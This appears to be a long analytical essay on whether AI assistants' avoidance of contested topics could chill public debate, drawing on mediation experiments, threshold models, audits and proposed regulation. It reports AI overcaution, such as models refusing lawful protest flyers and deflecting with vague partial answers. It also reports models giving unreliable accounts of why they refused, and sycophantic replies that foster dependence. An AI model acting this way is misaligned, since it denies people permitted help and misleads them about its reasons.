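The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested in 2024, goes further by letting people put their views to a mediator instead of to each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a number of statements, perhaps 32, that the group might accept. A second model predicts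 how each member would rank them, and the system combines those rankings like votes in an election. The members choose one of the leading statements and write criticisms of it, and the system produces a new set of statements in response.

People endorsed these statements more than ones human mediators wrote, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the criticisms gave the minority more weight than that. Someone who would never have argued with the majority in person could therefore have some influence on what the group said.

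Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in public deliberation, partly because peers punish people who disagree with their own side and AI can help those people express their disagreement. But they warn that language models often leave out minority opinions when summarising what a large group has said. The Habermas Machine is less likely to do this because it predicts a ranking for every member, whereas an ordinary summary can omit someone's view without the system detecting it.

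All of these systems depend on a model that will state contested views. A mediator that wouldn't describe the case against abortion could not represent people who oppose abortion. Avoidance would then do more harm than in a private chat, because those people's views would be missing from a statement presented as the whole group's.

People may also stay away from discussions run by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK about being contacted by a political campaign. Respondents found contact from a chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human, and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, but it didn't consistently make them less willing to take part. However, the same researchers had found in 2025 that people were less willing to join a public deliberation if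 an AI would be running it. Using an AI may make it easier for those who attend to speak, while keeping away others who would have come to an ordinary meeting.

### Rehearsal or replacement?

Suppose someone raised in a devout family has begun to doubt their religion and spends an evening discussing it with Claude. They might come away with clearer thoughts and the courage to tell a brother, or they might feel that they have already talked about it and no longer need to. No study appears to have measured which outcome is more common.

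There are some reasons to expect rehearsal to help. In Song and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the students recognised that the chatbot had supported their discussion, for instance by giving them background information quickly. The Snowden survey and the experiments on social cover also found that people are readier to speak when they feel well informed or have a reason to give. But unlike the students, the doubter has to start the discussion.

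The case that assistants replace conversations between people rests on what people say they like about chatbots. If someone takes their doubts to an assistant so as not to burden a friend, the friend never hears them. The friend also can't say that they have had the same doubts, which may be the more serious loss. A thousand members of the same church could each confess their doubts to an assistant and still believe they were the only one who had any.

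Whether avoiding contested topics does any harm depends on how talking with an assistant affects people's later conversations with each other. If people use assistants to rehearse, they lose some practice when an assistant refuses, and some later conversations may never happen. If they use assistants in place of other people, a refusal could send them back to those people. Some people probably do the first and others the second. A voter can ask a sister instead, but a religious doubter in a devout family may have nobody else to ask, and is more likely to drop the subject.

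An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose a subject that participants say they find hard to raise, then randomly give them an assistant that discusses it fully, one that avoids it, or none at all. For the next few weeks, participants would keep a diary of whom they talked to about the subject and who brought it up. The comparison with people who had no assistant matters most, because it would show whether talking to a machine adds to conversation with other people or replaces it. The diary would also record when someone asked a relative because the assistant had refused.

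## Could small effects on individuals narrow a whole public debate?

People decide whether to speak partly by watching whether others do. If an assistant's avoidance of a topic made a few people quieter about it, their silence could discourage others, including people who have never used an assistant. An effect too small to notice in any one person could grow this way, and how far it grows depends on how strongly people react to each other.

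### When one person makes the difference

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example of how much can depend on one person. A hundred people are milling around in a square where a riot might start. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

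If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window, nobody would join in, and the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The same could happen in a company where each of 100 employees will criticise a plan only after a certain number of colleagues have done so. An assistant that made one of them slightly more cautious could, in principle, keep nearly all the others from speaking up.

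That result depends on everyone following their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25. When everyone followed their threshold, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups, and participation stalled in the rest. When people went against their threshold about 3% of the time, participation rose to nearly 100% within 25 rounds. This randomness often restarted a stalled group but never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded.

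Groups of ten remained unpredictable even with the randomness. One cautious person might therefore silence a dinner table or a small committee, but is unlikely to silence a country, where somebody is always willing to speak up.

Threshold models are also better at describing how silence ends than how it begins. In Granovetter's basic version, people who join in never drop out. *The dynamics of opinion expression* (2019) notes that earlier threshold models of speech apply only where an opinion is already suppressed. Those models can show how an assistant might help maintain an existing taboo, but not how it would create one.

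### Opinions people hide

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why public opinion can stay the same for years and then change suddenly. In 1987 he coined the term *preference falsification* for when social pressure leads people to publicly express preferences they don't hold. This goes further than self-censorship, because people back a view they privately reject instead of just keeping quiet.

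Kuran argued in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* that a policy most people dislike can survive because each critic sees only apparent supporters. If a few people criticize it openly, others who were waiting for slightly more open opposition join them, and the apparent support can collapse quickly. He used this argument to explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989.

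An assistant's refusal seems unlikely to make users feign an opinion, since it gives them no opinion to feign. But Kuran also described a slower harm that is more relevant to assistants. People who hide a view also hide the facts and arguments for it, so their children may never hear them and may come to support the status quo sincerely. An assistant that withheld the same arguments would leave people with one fewer place to find them. Kuran thought this harm was most likely in closed societies, and less likely where a few dissenters kept publicising the alternatives, so it is a bigger concern in China than in the US.

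### A worked example

A simple model shows how a small loss could grow. Suppose the share of people who talk about a subject changes from month to month like this:

share next month = *a* + *b* × share this month

Here *a* is the share who would speak even if nobody else did, and *b* is how strongly people respond to each other. If *b* is 0.4, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share speaking this month raises next month's share by 4 points. The share eventually settles at *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 50% when *a* is 30% and *b* is 0.4.

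This is a version of Granovetter's model in which thresholds are evenly spread. In his crowd of 100, *b* is 1 because each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so a single gap could stop the riot. When *b* is below 1, the effect of losing one speaker shrinks with each round.

Suppose that 30% of people use an assistant on the subject, it avoids the subject with 20% of those users, and each of them becomes 10 percentage points less likely to speak. The direct loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.6 points. If *b* is 0.4, their silence causes a further loss of 0.24 points the next month, then about 0.1, and so on, with the total approaching 1 point. In general, the final loss is the direct loss multiplied by 1/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.8, it is 3 points.

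The inputs are illustrative, and some are probably too high. Pew's figure for election questions is 8%, well below the assumed 30%, though nobody has a good figure for religion or sex. The 20% is a guess, because the audits didn't sample ordinary conversations. The 10 points is also a guess, and the weakest of the three. The earlier calculation from spiral-of-silence research suggested closer to 1 point, even if a refusal noticeably changed a user's impression of what others think.

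### How strongly people respond to each other

In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) come closest to measuring *b* for speech. They asked Americans for their views on transgender women in women's sports and on whether people are too sensitive about race, then asked permission to post each answer on a public Twitter page under the respondent's name. Before deciding, some respondents learned that 60% or 67% of an earlier group had given permission, depending on the topic. Others learned that only 13% or 7% had. Both sets of figures were true because they came from different US states.

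People who saw the high figures were about 5 points more willing to publish. The high and low figures differed by about 54 points on average, which implies that *b* is roughly 0.1. At that value, the 0.6-point loss grows only to about 0.67 points.

Those figures described strangers, and people may respond more strongly to friends. The effect also appeared only among people who had not just read a warning about online backlash. Other people's speech can also make someone less likely to speak. Morales and Samahita cite studies in which people held back from political action because they expected others to do it for them. If *b* were −0.2, the 0.6-point loss would shrink to 0.5, because some people would speak up when others went quiet.

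Research on other behaviour gives higher values. In *The Social Multiplier* (2002), Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman use the same formula, 1/(1 − *b*), and note that the multiplier is rarely large unless *b* is at least about a third. At Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random, they estimated a multiplier of 1.4 for joining campus social groups among students on the same floor, and 2.2 among those in the same dormitory. In the formula, these would correspond to a *b* of about 0.3 and 0.5.

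People are probably more likely to copy their friends in joining a group than in voicing an opinion, so these values may be too high for speech. Glaeser and colleagues also estimated a multiplier of 8.2 for crime across the whole US, but said they didn't necessarily believe that people influence each other that much. People in the same place often behave alike for other reasons, which can look like influence.

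The table shows how the final loss, in percentage points, changes with *b* and with the other inputs.

| Scenario | Direct loss | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.4 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Only 8% use an assistant on the subject | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Avoidance makes each affected user 1 point less likely to speak | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
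| Every user meets avoidance | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 15 |

A value of 0.8 is hard to defend as an average, but *b* could be high for a particular subject at a particular time. If many people's thresholds are just below the number of people now speaking, losing a few speakers could silence many others. Researchers would struggle to identify such a subject in advance, because people rarely know their own thresholds and nobody else can observe them.

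### What would make the loss bigger or smaller

The outcome in the last row of the table is the most worrying, and it could happen if every assistant avoided the same subject. Many products already run on a small number of models. Writing as a member of the Oversight Board, Suzor says in *An Export We Don't Want* that governments, companies and international organisations increasingly rely on applications built on these models. A school's homework tutor and a library's chatbot might refuse the same question because both use the same model.

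A user who didn't know this could mistake the two refusals for independent evidence. In the earlier example, one refusal raised a user's estimate of the chance that a subject was taboo from 20% to 33%. A second refusal that seemed independent would raise it to 50%, even though it added no new information.

The audits described earlier show that today's leading models don't all avoid the same subjects. Even on criticism of restrictive governments, where their refusals overlapped most clearly, some models refused nothing. While these differences last, concentration is more a future risk than an explanation of anything happening now.

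Training could create a slower feedback loop. Models learn from what people have written, so if people wrote less about a subject, later models would have less new text about it to learn from. This would take years, and the older text would still exist.

The news, friends and rival assistants would all reduce the loss, and some people may react to a refusal by talking more. If a third of the people whose assistant avoided a topic became 10 points more likely to speak, and the rest became 10 points less likely, the direct loss would fall from 0.6 points to 0.2.

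Getting an answer could also make people more willing to speak. In the example, 24% of the population asks an assistant about the subject and gets a proper reply. If that made each of them 2.5 percentage points more likely to speak, it would cancel the whole loss from avoidance. The same feedback would amplify this gain, so a society whose assistants avoid some questions could still talk more than it would without assistants, though perhaps less than if they answered everything.

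### What a narrower debate would lose

A public debate narrows when it loses whole subjects, positions on a subject, or reasons for those positions. It can stay just as broad when fewer people speak. If the share of people who talk about immigration fell from 50% to 49% and all sides lost speakers equally, people would still hear every position they heard before.

AI assistants are unlikely to make a whole country stop discussing a subject, since newspapers and politicians would keep raising it. A family could more easily stop, because often only one member would have brought the subject up. But if that person's chance of raising it fell from 50% to 49%, the family would hardly notice.

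A position can become underrepresented when avoidance falls mostly on one side. Suppose a fifth of people hold a view, and the whole direct loss of 0.6 points comes from them. Their willingness to speak then falls by 3 points. If they respond only to each other and *b* is 0.4, their willingness eventually falls by 5 points in total, say from 50% to 45%. If everyone else still speaks half the time, this group's share of the people speaking drops from 20% to about 18%, which is a small but real distortion.

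The reasons behind people's opinions may be the easiest part of a public debate to lose without anyone noticing. People could keep saying they oppose a policy after forgetting the best argument against it. Refusals by AI assistants are unlikely to cause this while most leading models supply arguments on request. But assistants that answer everyone could also cause some of this loss, if millions of people started repeating the same few arguments.

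### When people speak but hide what they think

A debate can also become less useful even if no one stops speaking. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) tested this with 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses. The students rated their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and removing Confederate statues. Braghieri promised half of them anonymity and told the others that fellow students would see their individual answers, hinting that their names might be attached.

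On average, the second group's answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. Answers about less sensitive subjects, such as school uniforms and import tariffs, barely changed.

Such a shift doesn't have to mislead anyone. In Braghieri's example, readers of recommendation letters know that the praise is inflated and can allow for it. But some students care much more than others about what people think of them, so a listener can't tell who is sincere and who is being careful.

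In the 2023 round of the experiment, Braghieri measured how much less informative students' public answers were than anonymous ones by using both to predict other things about the students. Given one student who identified as a Democrat and one who didn't, predictions based on anonymous answers would pick out the Democrat about 82% of the time, compared with 75% for public answers. For predicting who would donate to a charity that supports transgender athletes, the figures were 83% for anonymous answers and 73% for public ones.

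By another measure, public statements were 30% to 50% less informative than private ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Bocconi University, where Braghieri works. Other students tended to take the public answers at face value unless the researchers drew attention to social pressure. They would therefore have misjudged what their classmates thought, which is how pluralistic ignorance can persist.

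The experiment shows that counting speakers can miss much of the damage from social pressure. But the students felt pressure because their classmates might read their answers, and a private chat with an assistant has no such audience. An assistant could add to this pressure only by convincing users that their classmates would disapprove, and no study has shown that assistants do this. The students also had to answer every question, whereas in ordinary life many of them could have changed the subject.

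### Who would lose most

People who already hold back would probably lose most if AI assistants avoided topics unevenly. In Morales and Samahita's experiments, 24% of people were willing to publish their views under their own names. The share was about 40% among people with strongly liberal views, lower among those with conservative views, and lowest among moderates. Braghieri found that independents and Republicans adjusted their public answers more than Democrats did. Both studies date from 2019 to 2023 and used topics on which liberal views were safer to express, so the pattern might reverse on other topics or in a conservative town.

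If assistants consistently avoided the views that people were already reluctant to voice, the two effects would add up. The audits don't show this pattern, because models differ in which side they avoid more.

Whether people voice a view depends on who talks to whom as well as on how many people hold it. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) models people who speak more when others respond with support and less when others challenge them. In this model, a minority whose members mostly talk to each other can stay loud, and can even silence a majority whose members rarely hear any support. People with an unpopular view and nobody around them who shares it are therefore more easily silenced than an organised group of the same size. They may also be the most likely to raise the subject with an assistant.

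Avoidance that varies by country affects a different group of people. People in Thailand or Saudi Arabia already risk prosecution for criticising their rulers, so an assistant's refusal gives them little extra reason to stay silent. Suzor reports that models were more likely to advise against protesting under restrictive governments, often because of the legal risks and the danger. That can be sensible advice for someone who lives under one.

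Refusing to help makes much less sense when a Thai student in Australia wants to print a lawful flyer criticizing the king. The student can write it unaided or use a more willing model, so the refusal may cause only a short delay. But people abroad are often the only ones who can safely voice such criticism, and if they say less, people in Thailand can't easily make up for it.

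## What could be done about it, and at what cost?

Nobody has shown that people talk less about contested topics because assistants avoid them, so a remedy is easier to justify if it has few drawbacks or is useful for other reasons. Better answers about abortion, for example, are worth having even if they never affect what people discuss with each other. A law that lets officials judge those answers would need much stronger evidence.

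### Answering more questions

The most direct remedy is for assistants to discuss contested topics more often. When someone asks whether their country should accept more refugees, the assistant can set out the main positions and the best reasons for each without choosing one. The user then gets arguments to try out on other people, instead of a refusal that could make the topic seem taboo. Most leading models already supply arguments on request, so most of the remaining gains are in persuasive writing, criticism of restrictive governments, and requests for an opinion that models refuse without discussing the topic.

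Developers have to decide which positions on a contested topic count as the main ones. An answer would mislead people if it gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism and the evidence that they don't. The assistant can say how much expert support each position has, but some users will see that as taking sides.

A developer could also train a model to refuse fewer requests of every kind, including requests to write one-sided posts. The Oversight Board's tests suggest what else such a model might write. As well as flyers and limericks, the Board asked for satire depicting violence against the authorities and for justifications of such violence. Eight of the ten models refused at least 91% of these requests. Grok 4 Fast refused 73% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 72%, and they were also the only two models that refused none of the flyers and limericks. When asked to justify violence,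 Gemini 3 Flash did so 46% of the time, sometimes by defending the killing of tyrants.

A model can be willing to criticize governments and still refuse to endorse violence. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer and limerick requested about the five permissive places and refused 91% of the violent requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 7% of the flyers and limericks and over 97% of the violent requests.

Many people also don't want assistants to be more open. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators* describes a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, for example. These answers suggest that a company whose assistant writes anything lawful will upset many of its customers. They don't show that people want assistants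 to avoid religion, since someone could oppose AI-written insults to a religion and still want a frank explanation of its critics' arguments.

### Refusing without implying a taboo

When an assistant declines to discuss a subject, it can give the true reason, make clear that the subject is open to discussion, and suggest other sources. These steps are meant to change what users conclude from a refusal.

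The Oversight Board gives an example that could be much better. Asked for a flyer for a protest against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't write anything critical of him or anything that broke lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy. The request came from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply. If Google really had a rule against such flyers, the assistant could say:

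> I can't write this flyer because Google doesn't allow me to write protest material about the Thai king. The rule doesn't mean there is anything wrong with criticising him. Criticising the monarchy can lead to prison in Thailand, so the risks depend on where you are. I can explain the main arguments for and against reforming the monarchy, and human rights groups publish reports on the protests and the law.

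This version makes the company responsible for the refusal and gives the user somewhere to go next. It also warns anyone in Thailand, who could get into serious trouble if an assistant simply told them the subject was open. Writing the flyer would still be better for the user in Australia.

Assistants can't easily give the true reason for a refusal. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, however confident they sound. Claude Opus 4 once gave four reasons for refusing to write protest material, including that it could be inflammatory and could put people at risk, but possibly none of them was the cause. Telling a model to be honest won't fix this, because it may have no way of knowing its reasons.

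When developers have written a rule themselves, they know the reason for it and can give the model an accurate explanation to pass on to users. They can also attach a standard notice when a filter blocks an answer. But if the model learned to avoid a topic by accident in training, an honest refusal would have to read something like "I'm declining this, and I can't reliably tell you why", which users would probably find maddening.

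Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to tell people that a subject is open to discussion. It could backfire, since someone who hears that it's fine to talk about religion may start to wonder who thinks it isn't. In the experiment where the robot Pepper either scolded a student or gently questioned the request, the wording made no difference to what people thought permissible. Pointing people to other sources is probably safer. It has few drawbacks and, if the sources are good, it helps even people who already think the subject is taboo.

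### The refusals that users like best

Companies that design refusals around what users like could make avoidance harder to see. In the refusal-style experiment described earlier, Zheng and colleagues found that partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and they recommend that assistants give more of them. But they define a partial answer as one that is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and say that it creates an illusion of compliance, which makes it a deflection when the topic is contested.

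Zheng and colleagues were writing about potentially harmful requests, where leaving out details can protect somebody, but a question about refugee policy has no dangerous details to leave out. They also found that models rarely gave partial answers on their own, and that reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training, scored them too low. If developers trained models to give more partial answers without distinguishing harmful requests from merely controversial ones, deflections could become much more common.

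A smooth deflection may still distort people's sense of what is acceptable to discuss less than an open refusal does, because users who don't notice it can't take it as a sign that the topic is taboo. But those users won't know that an argument is missing. An assistant could instead give a partial answer and say what it has left out. This would presumably bring back some of the resentment, though nobody has measured how much.

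### Telling people what others think

An assistant could also correct people's mistaken impressions of public opinion, whatever caused them. The best-known evidence that this can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have traditionally had the final say on whether their wives work. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but the men guessed, on average, that only 63% of the others in their session agreed.

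The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The shares who had been to an interview were 6% and 1%. The informed men's wives were also slightly more likely to be working outside the home, but that difference could easily have been chance.

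So one true number affected an important family decision months later. It would be hard for an assistant to have the same effect, partly because the men heard about people from their own area who were sitting in the same room, while an assistant would usually have to quote a national poll of strangers. Signing up for a job service also didn't require anyone to defend a controversial opinion in public. In Morales and Samahita's experiment on publishing opinions under one's own name, figures that differed by about 54 points changed people's willingness to publish by only about 5 points.

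The correction also worked in Riyadh because the truth was encouraging. Someone who opposes abortion in a liberal city might learn from an accurate poll that even fewer neighbours agree than they had thought. If the spiral of silence is real, the poll would make that person quieter. An assistant that mentioned polls only when the results would encourage users to speak would be manipulating them.

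It may be better for assistants to tell people how many others are willing to discuss a subject. In the Snowden survey, for example, 86% were willing to talk about government surveillance in at least one face-to-face setting. A nervous person could learn from that figure that the conversation is normal, without learning which opinion is more popular. Pollsters rarely ask this about other subjects, so somebody would have to pay for the surveys. Assistants would also have to report the results correctly, and their record on election facts gives little reason to assume they would.

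### Testing assistants in public

Repeated public audits can pressure companies to reduce avoidance. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, it scored about 78% on SpeechMap's test of controversial requests, although xAI's models typically score above 90%. After the results came out, someone from xAI asked SpeechMap to test the model again. The company had changed its hidden instructions to reduce refusals, and the version that reasons before answering now scored 94.1%, up from 77.5%. The other version improved even more. SpeechMap, which runs on volunteers and donations, calls this its first major success.

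The result is striking for such a cheap project, but xAI already wanted its models to refuse very little and learned from the audit that one of them fell short. OpenAI and Anthropic came 16th and 18th out of 19 laboratories in the same ranking, and Anthropic was still near the bottom in a later one. A company that doesn't share SpeechMap's goal may not care about a low score. The improvement also didn't carry over to every later model. Grok 4.20 scored low with reasoning switched off, so auditors have to repeat their tests with each release.

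Public tests can also give companies bad incentives. SpeechMap's position is that not every model should aim for 100%, but a public ranking gives companies a reason to raise their scores, and the score treats refusing to write an argument about taxes the same as refusing to write something cruel. Because the prompts are public, a company could also train its model to answer them without making it more open in general. Secret prompts would prevent this but make the results harder for others to check.

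An audit that reported refusals of lawful requests alongside compliance with harmful ones would give companies less reason to optimize for only one of those measures. The Oversight Board's study came close to this by testing both political criticism and calls for violence. Auditors would also need to count deflections and test the apps in several languages, which costs more than sending English prompts to an API.

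### Disclosing rules and government requests

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect what their models say, at any stage from training to after release, and to explain how each company responded. It also wants them to publish a policy for handling demands that conflict with international human rights law. Companies would tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure had led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and would name the country and the restriction involved.

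A case from India shows how a notice could help. According to FIRE, Google restricted what Gemini would say about Prime Minister Narendra Modi for much of 2024. The Indian government had accused the company of breaking the law after Gemini said that some experts had described policies he was accused of implementing as fascist. A user who got no answer about Modi that year could have assumed that Gemini was being polite, had a fault or was generally cautious about politics. A notice about the government's complaint would have ruled out most of those explanations.

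Social media companies such as Meta, Google and X already publish information about government requests to remove content. In 2024 Meta acted on the Oversight Board's advice to tell users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal. It also published evidence that the notices were reaching people.

A removed post differs from a refusal, however, because somebody decided to remove it. A model may refuse to criticise the Saudi crown prince only because of patterns in its training text, in which case there is no request to disclose. The Board admits it can't tell why the models it tested refused more often to criticise restrictive governments. Companies could at least test for this pattern of refusals before releasing a model, as part of the human rights checks the Board recommends. A basic test would take little work, since the Board found the pattern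 with only two kinds of request, a flyer and a limerick.

Notices could have unwanted effects too. A message about government pressure might make people suspect that the government can see their questions. In Stoycheff's experiment, hinting at surveillance chilled speech, but hinting at moderation didn't. Notices should therefore describe the rule and, if true, say that nobody has reported the user. People may also learn to ignore frequent notices, as they do with cookie banners. And a company that publishes a government's demands may lose access to that country, which could leave its users there with a more restricted local assistant.

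Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations, but the Board has no such authority over Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Those companies could adopt these measures voluntarily, or a government could require them to.

### American rules against ideological AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and lists critical race theory and systemic racism as examples of objectionable ideas. Developers can partly meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing things like a model's hidden instructions or test results.

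The order covers only what the government buys, but it could still affect the public if companies adjust the models they sell to everyone. It also does not clearly discourage avoidance. A company worried about a federal contract might decide that a model that says nothing about systemic racism is safer than one that discusses it at length.

A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy for the wider market that would explain how it applies the existing federal ban on deceptive business practices to AI. The FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological goals. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported for Reuters that the policy could affect companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating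 against specific groups.

The FTC stopped taking comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the official record still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date.

If the FTC adopted the policy, it might discourage some hidden rules about what an assistant may discuss. But the policy is mainly about distorted answers, and the agency would have less to object to if an assistant refused to answer. A cautious company could therefore have its assistant refuse more questions about race or gender, which is the opposite of what people worried about silence want.

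### Could governments use such rules to steer answers?

*The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a joint comment by the US advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, argues that the proposal would make the government an arbiter of truth. Developers choose a model's training data, how they train it and how it should behave, so there is no unaltered version for regulators to restore. An official who says a company has distorted an answer must therefore have some idea of what the answer should have been. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* similarly objects that the FTC would be deciding which views are truthful and which are deceptive.

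The three groups ask people to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would tell a paper that its readers expect the truth, and that it must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer about its ideology. Few Americans would accept this as ordinary consumer protection. The groups add that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

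In a May 2025 poll by FIRE, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. The restrictions on Gemini's answers about Modi show that a government can narrow what an assistant says without a new law.

Supporters can reply that the FTC objects to secrecy rather than to any particular opinion. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington, the proposal generally doesn't target errors caused by the technology's limitations, and companies may be able to reduce their liability with a prominent disclosure. A company could then still sell a progressive or conservative assistant if it clearly said so. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington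 think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because Americans increasingly get information through them.

This reply is less convincing because the proposal isn't neutral about which hidden objectives matter. Its examples include developers who correct what they believe are "historical injustices" or put "equity" ahead of accuracy, so companies can easily guess whose objectives the FTC has in mind. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. He contrasts this with the Oversight Board, which counted actual refusals, admitted that it didn't know their cause and asked mainly for transparency.

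A narrower rule that held companies to specific promises would avoid much of the problem. If ChatGPT had hidden instructions to praise one party, a regulator would not have to decide which party deserved praise to show that OpenAI had broken its promise about objectivity. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. But the rule would do little about avoidance that no company has promised to prevent, and it might lead companies to promise less.

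### The European approach

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. At least once a year, these companies must assess how their services could harm fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and information, and then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Independent auditors check their work, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Google Search is a designated service, so the duties can cover AI answers within it, but a stand-alone assistant would generally have to be designated separately.

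This gives officials less say over individual answers than the FTC's approach would. But the same assessment must also cover risks to elections and public debate, which can give companies a reason to avoid political topics. If a search engine's AI might give voters a wrong deadline, the company can reduce that risk by blocking election questions, as Google did with Gemini, but this also makes it harder for people to get information about candidates. Companies have more reason to worry about the wrong deadline, because a regulator can point to a screenshot of it but has no record of the conversations that blocking prevented.

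To correct the imbalance, the assessments could include refusal rates by subject and language. Regulators could then see, for instance, whether an assistant refused questions about Putin far more often in Russian than in English, as Urman and Makhortykh found with Google's chatbot. The drawbacks would be more paperwork and the temptation for officials to start saying which rates are too high.

### Choosing between assistants

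People can already get around much of this avoidance by switching assistants. Someone whose assistant refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king could try Grok. The three groups that oppose the FTC's proposal accept that concentration in the AI industry is a concern, but say the answer is to enforce competition law rather than regulate models' output.

A second assistant can also correct the impression that a subject is taboo. In the earlier invented example, a refusal raised a user's estimate of the chance that the subject was taboo from 20% to 33%. If another company's assistant, which refuses at the same rates but independently of the first, answers the question, the estimate falls back to 22%. Some apps let people send one question to several models, so comparing answers takes almost no effort.

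A choice of assistants helps only people who notice that theirs avoids a topic and are free to switch. Pupils may have to use their school's assistant, and employees may have to use their company's. In China, switching between domestic assistants wouldn't help much with politics because the same law applies to all of them.

People may also choose the assistant that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with AI models. Participants rated responses that took their side as better, and they were more likely to trust the models that gave those responses and to want to use them again. They also became less willing to repair the relationship. The study covered only personal disputes, but people probably also like hearing that they are right about immigration.

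An assistant that agrees with its users might well make them more willing to speak, since they would have arguments ready and might overestimate how common their view is. If liberals and conservatives each had their own, both sides could become more outspoken and worse at judging what the other side thinks, which would outweigh the benefit of slightly less silence. Companies could limit the damage by making an even-handed assistant the default and clearly labelling the alternatives, though the people most eager for agreement would probably be the first to switch.
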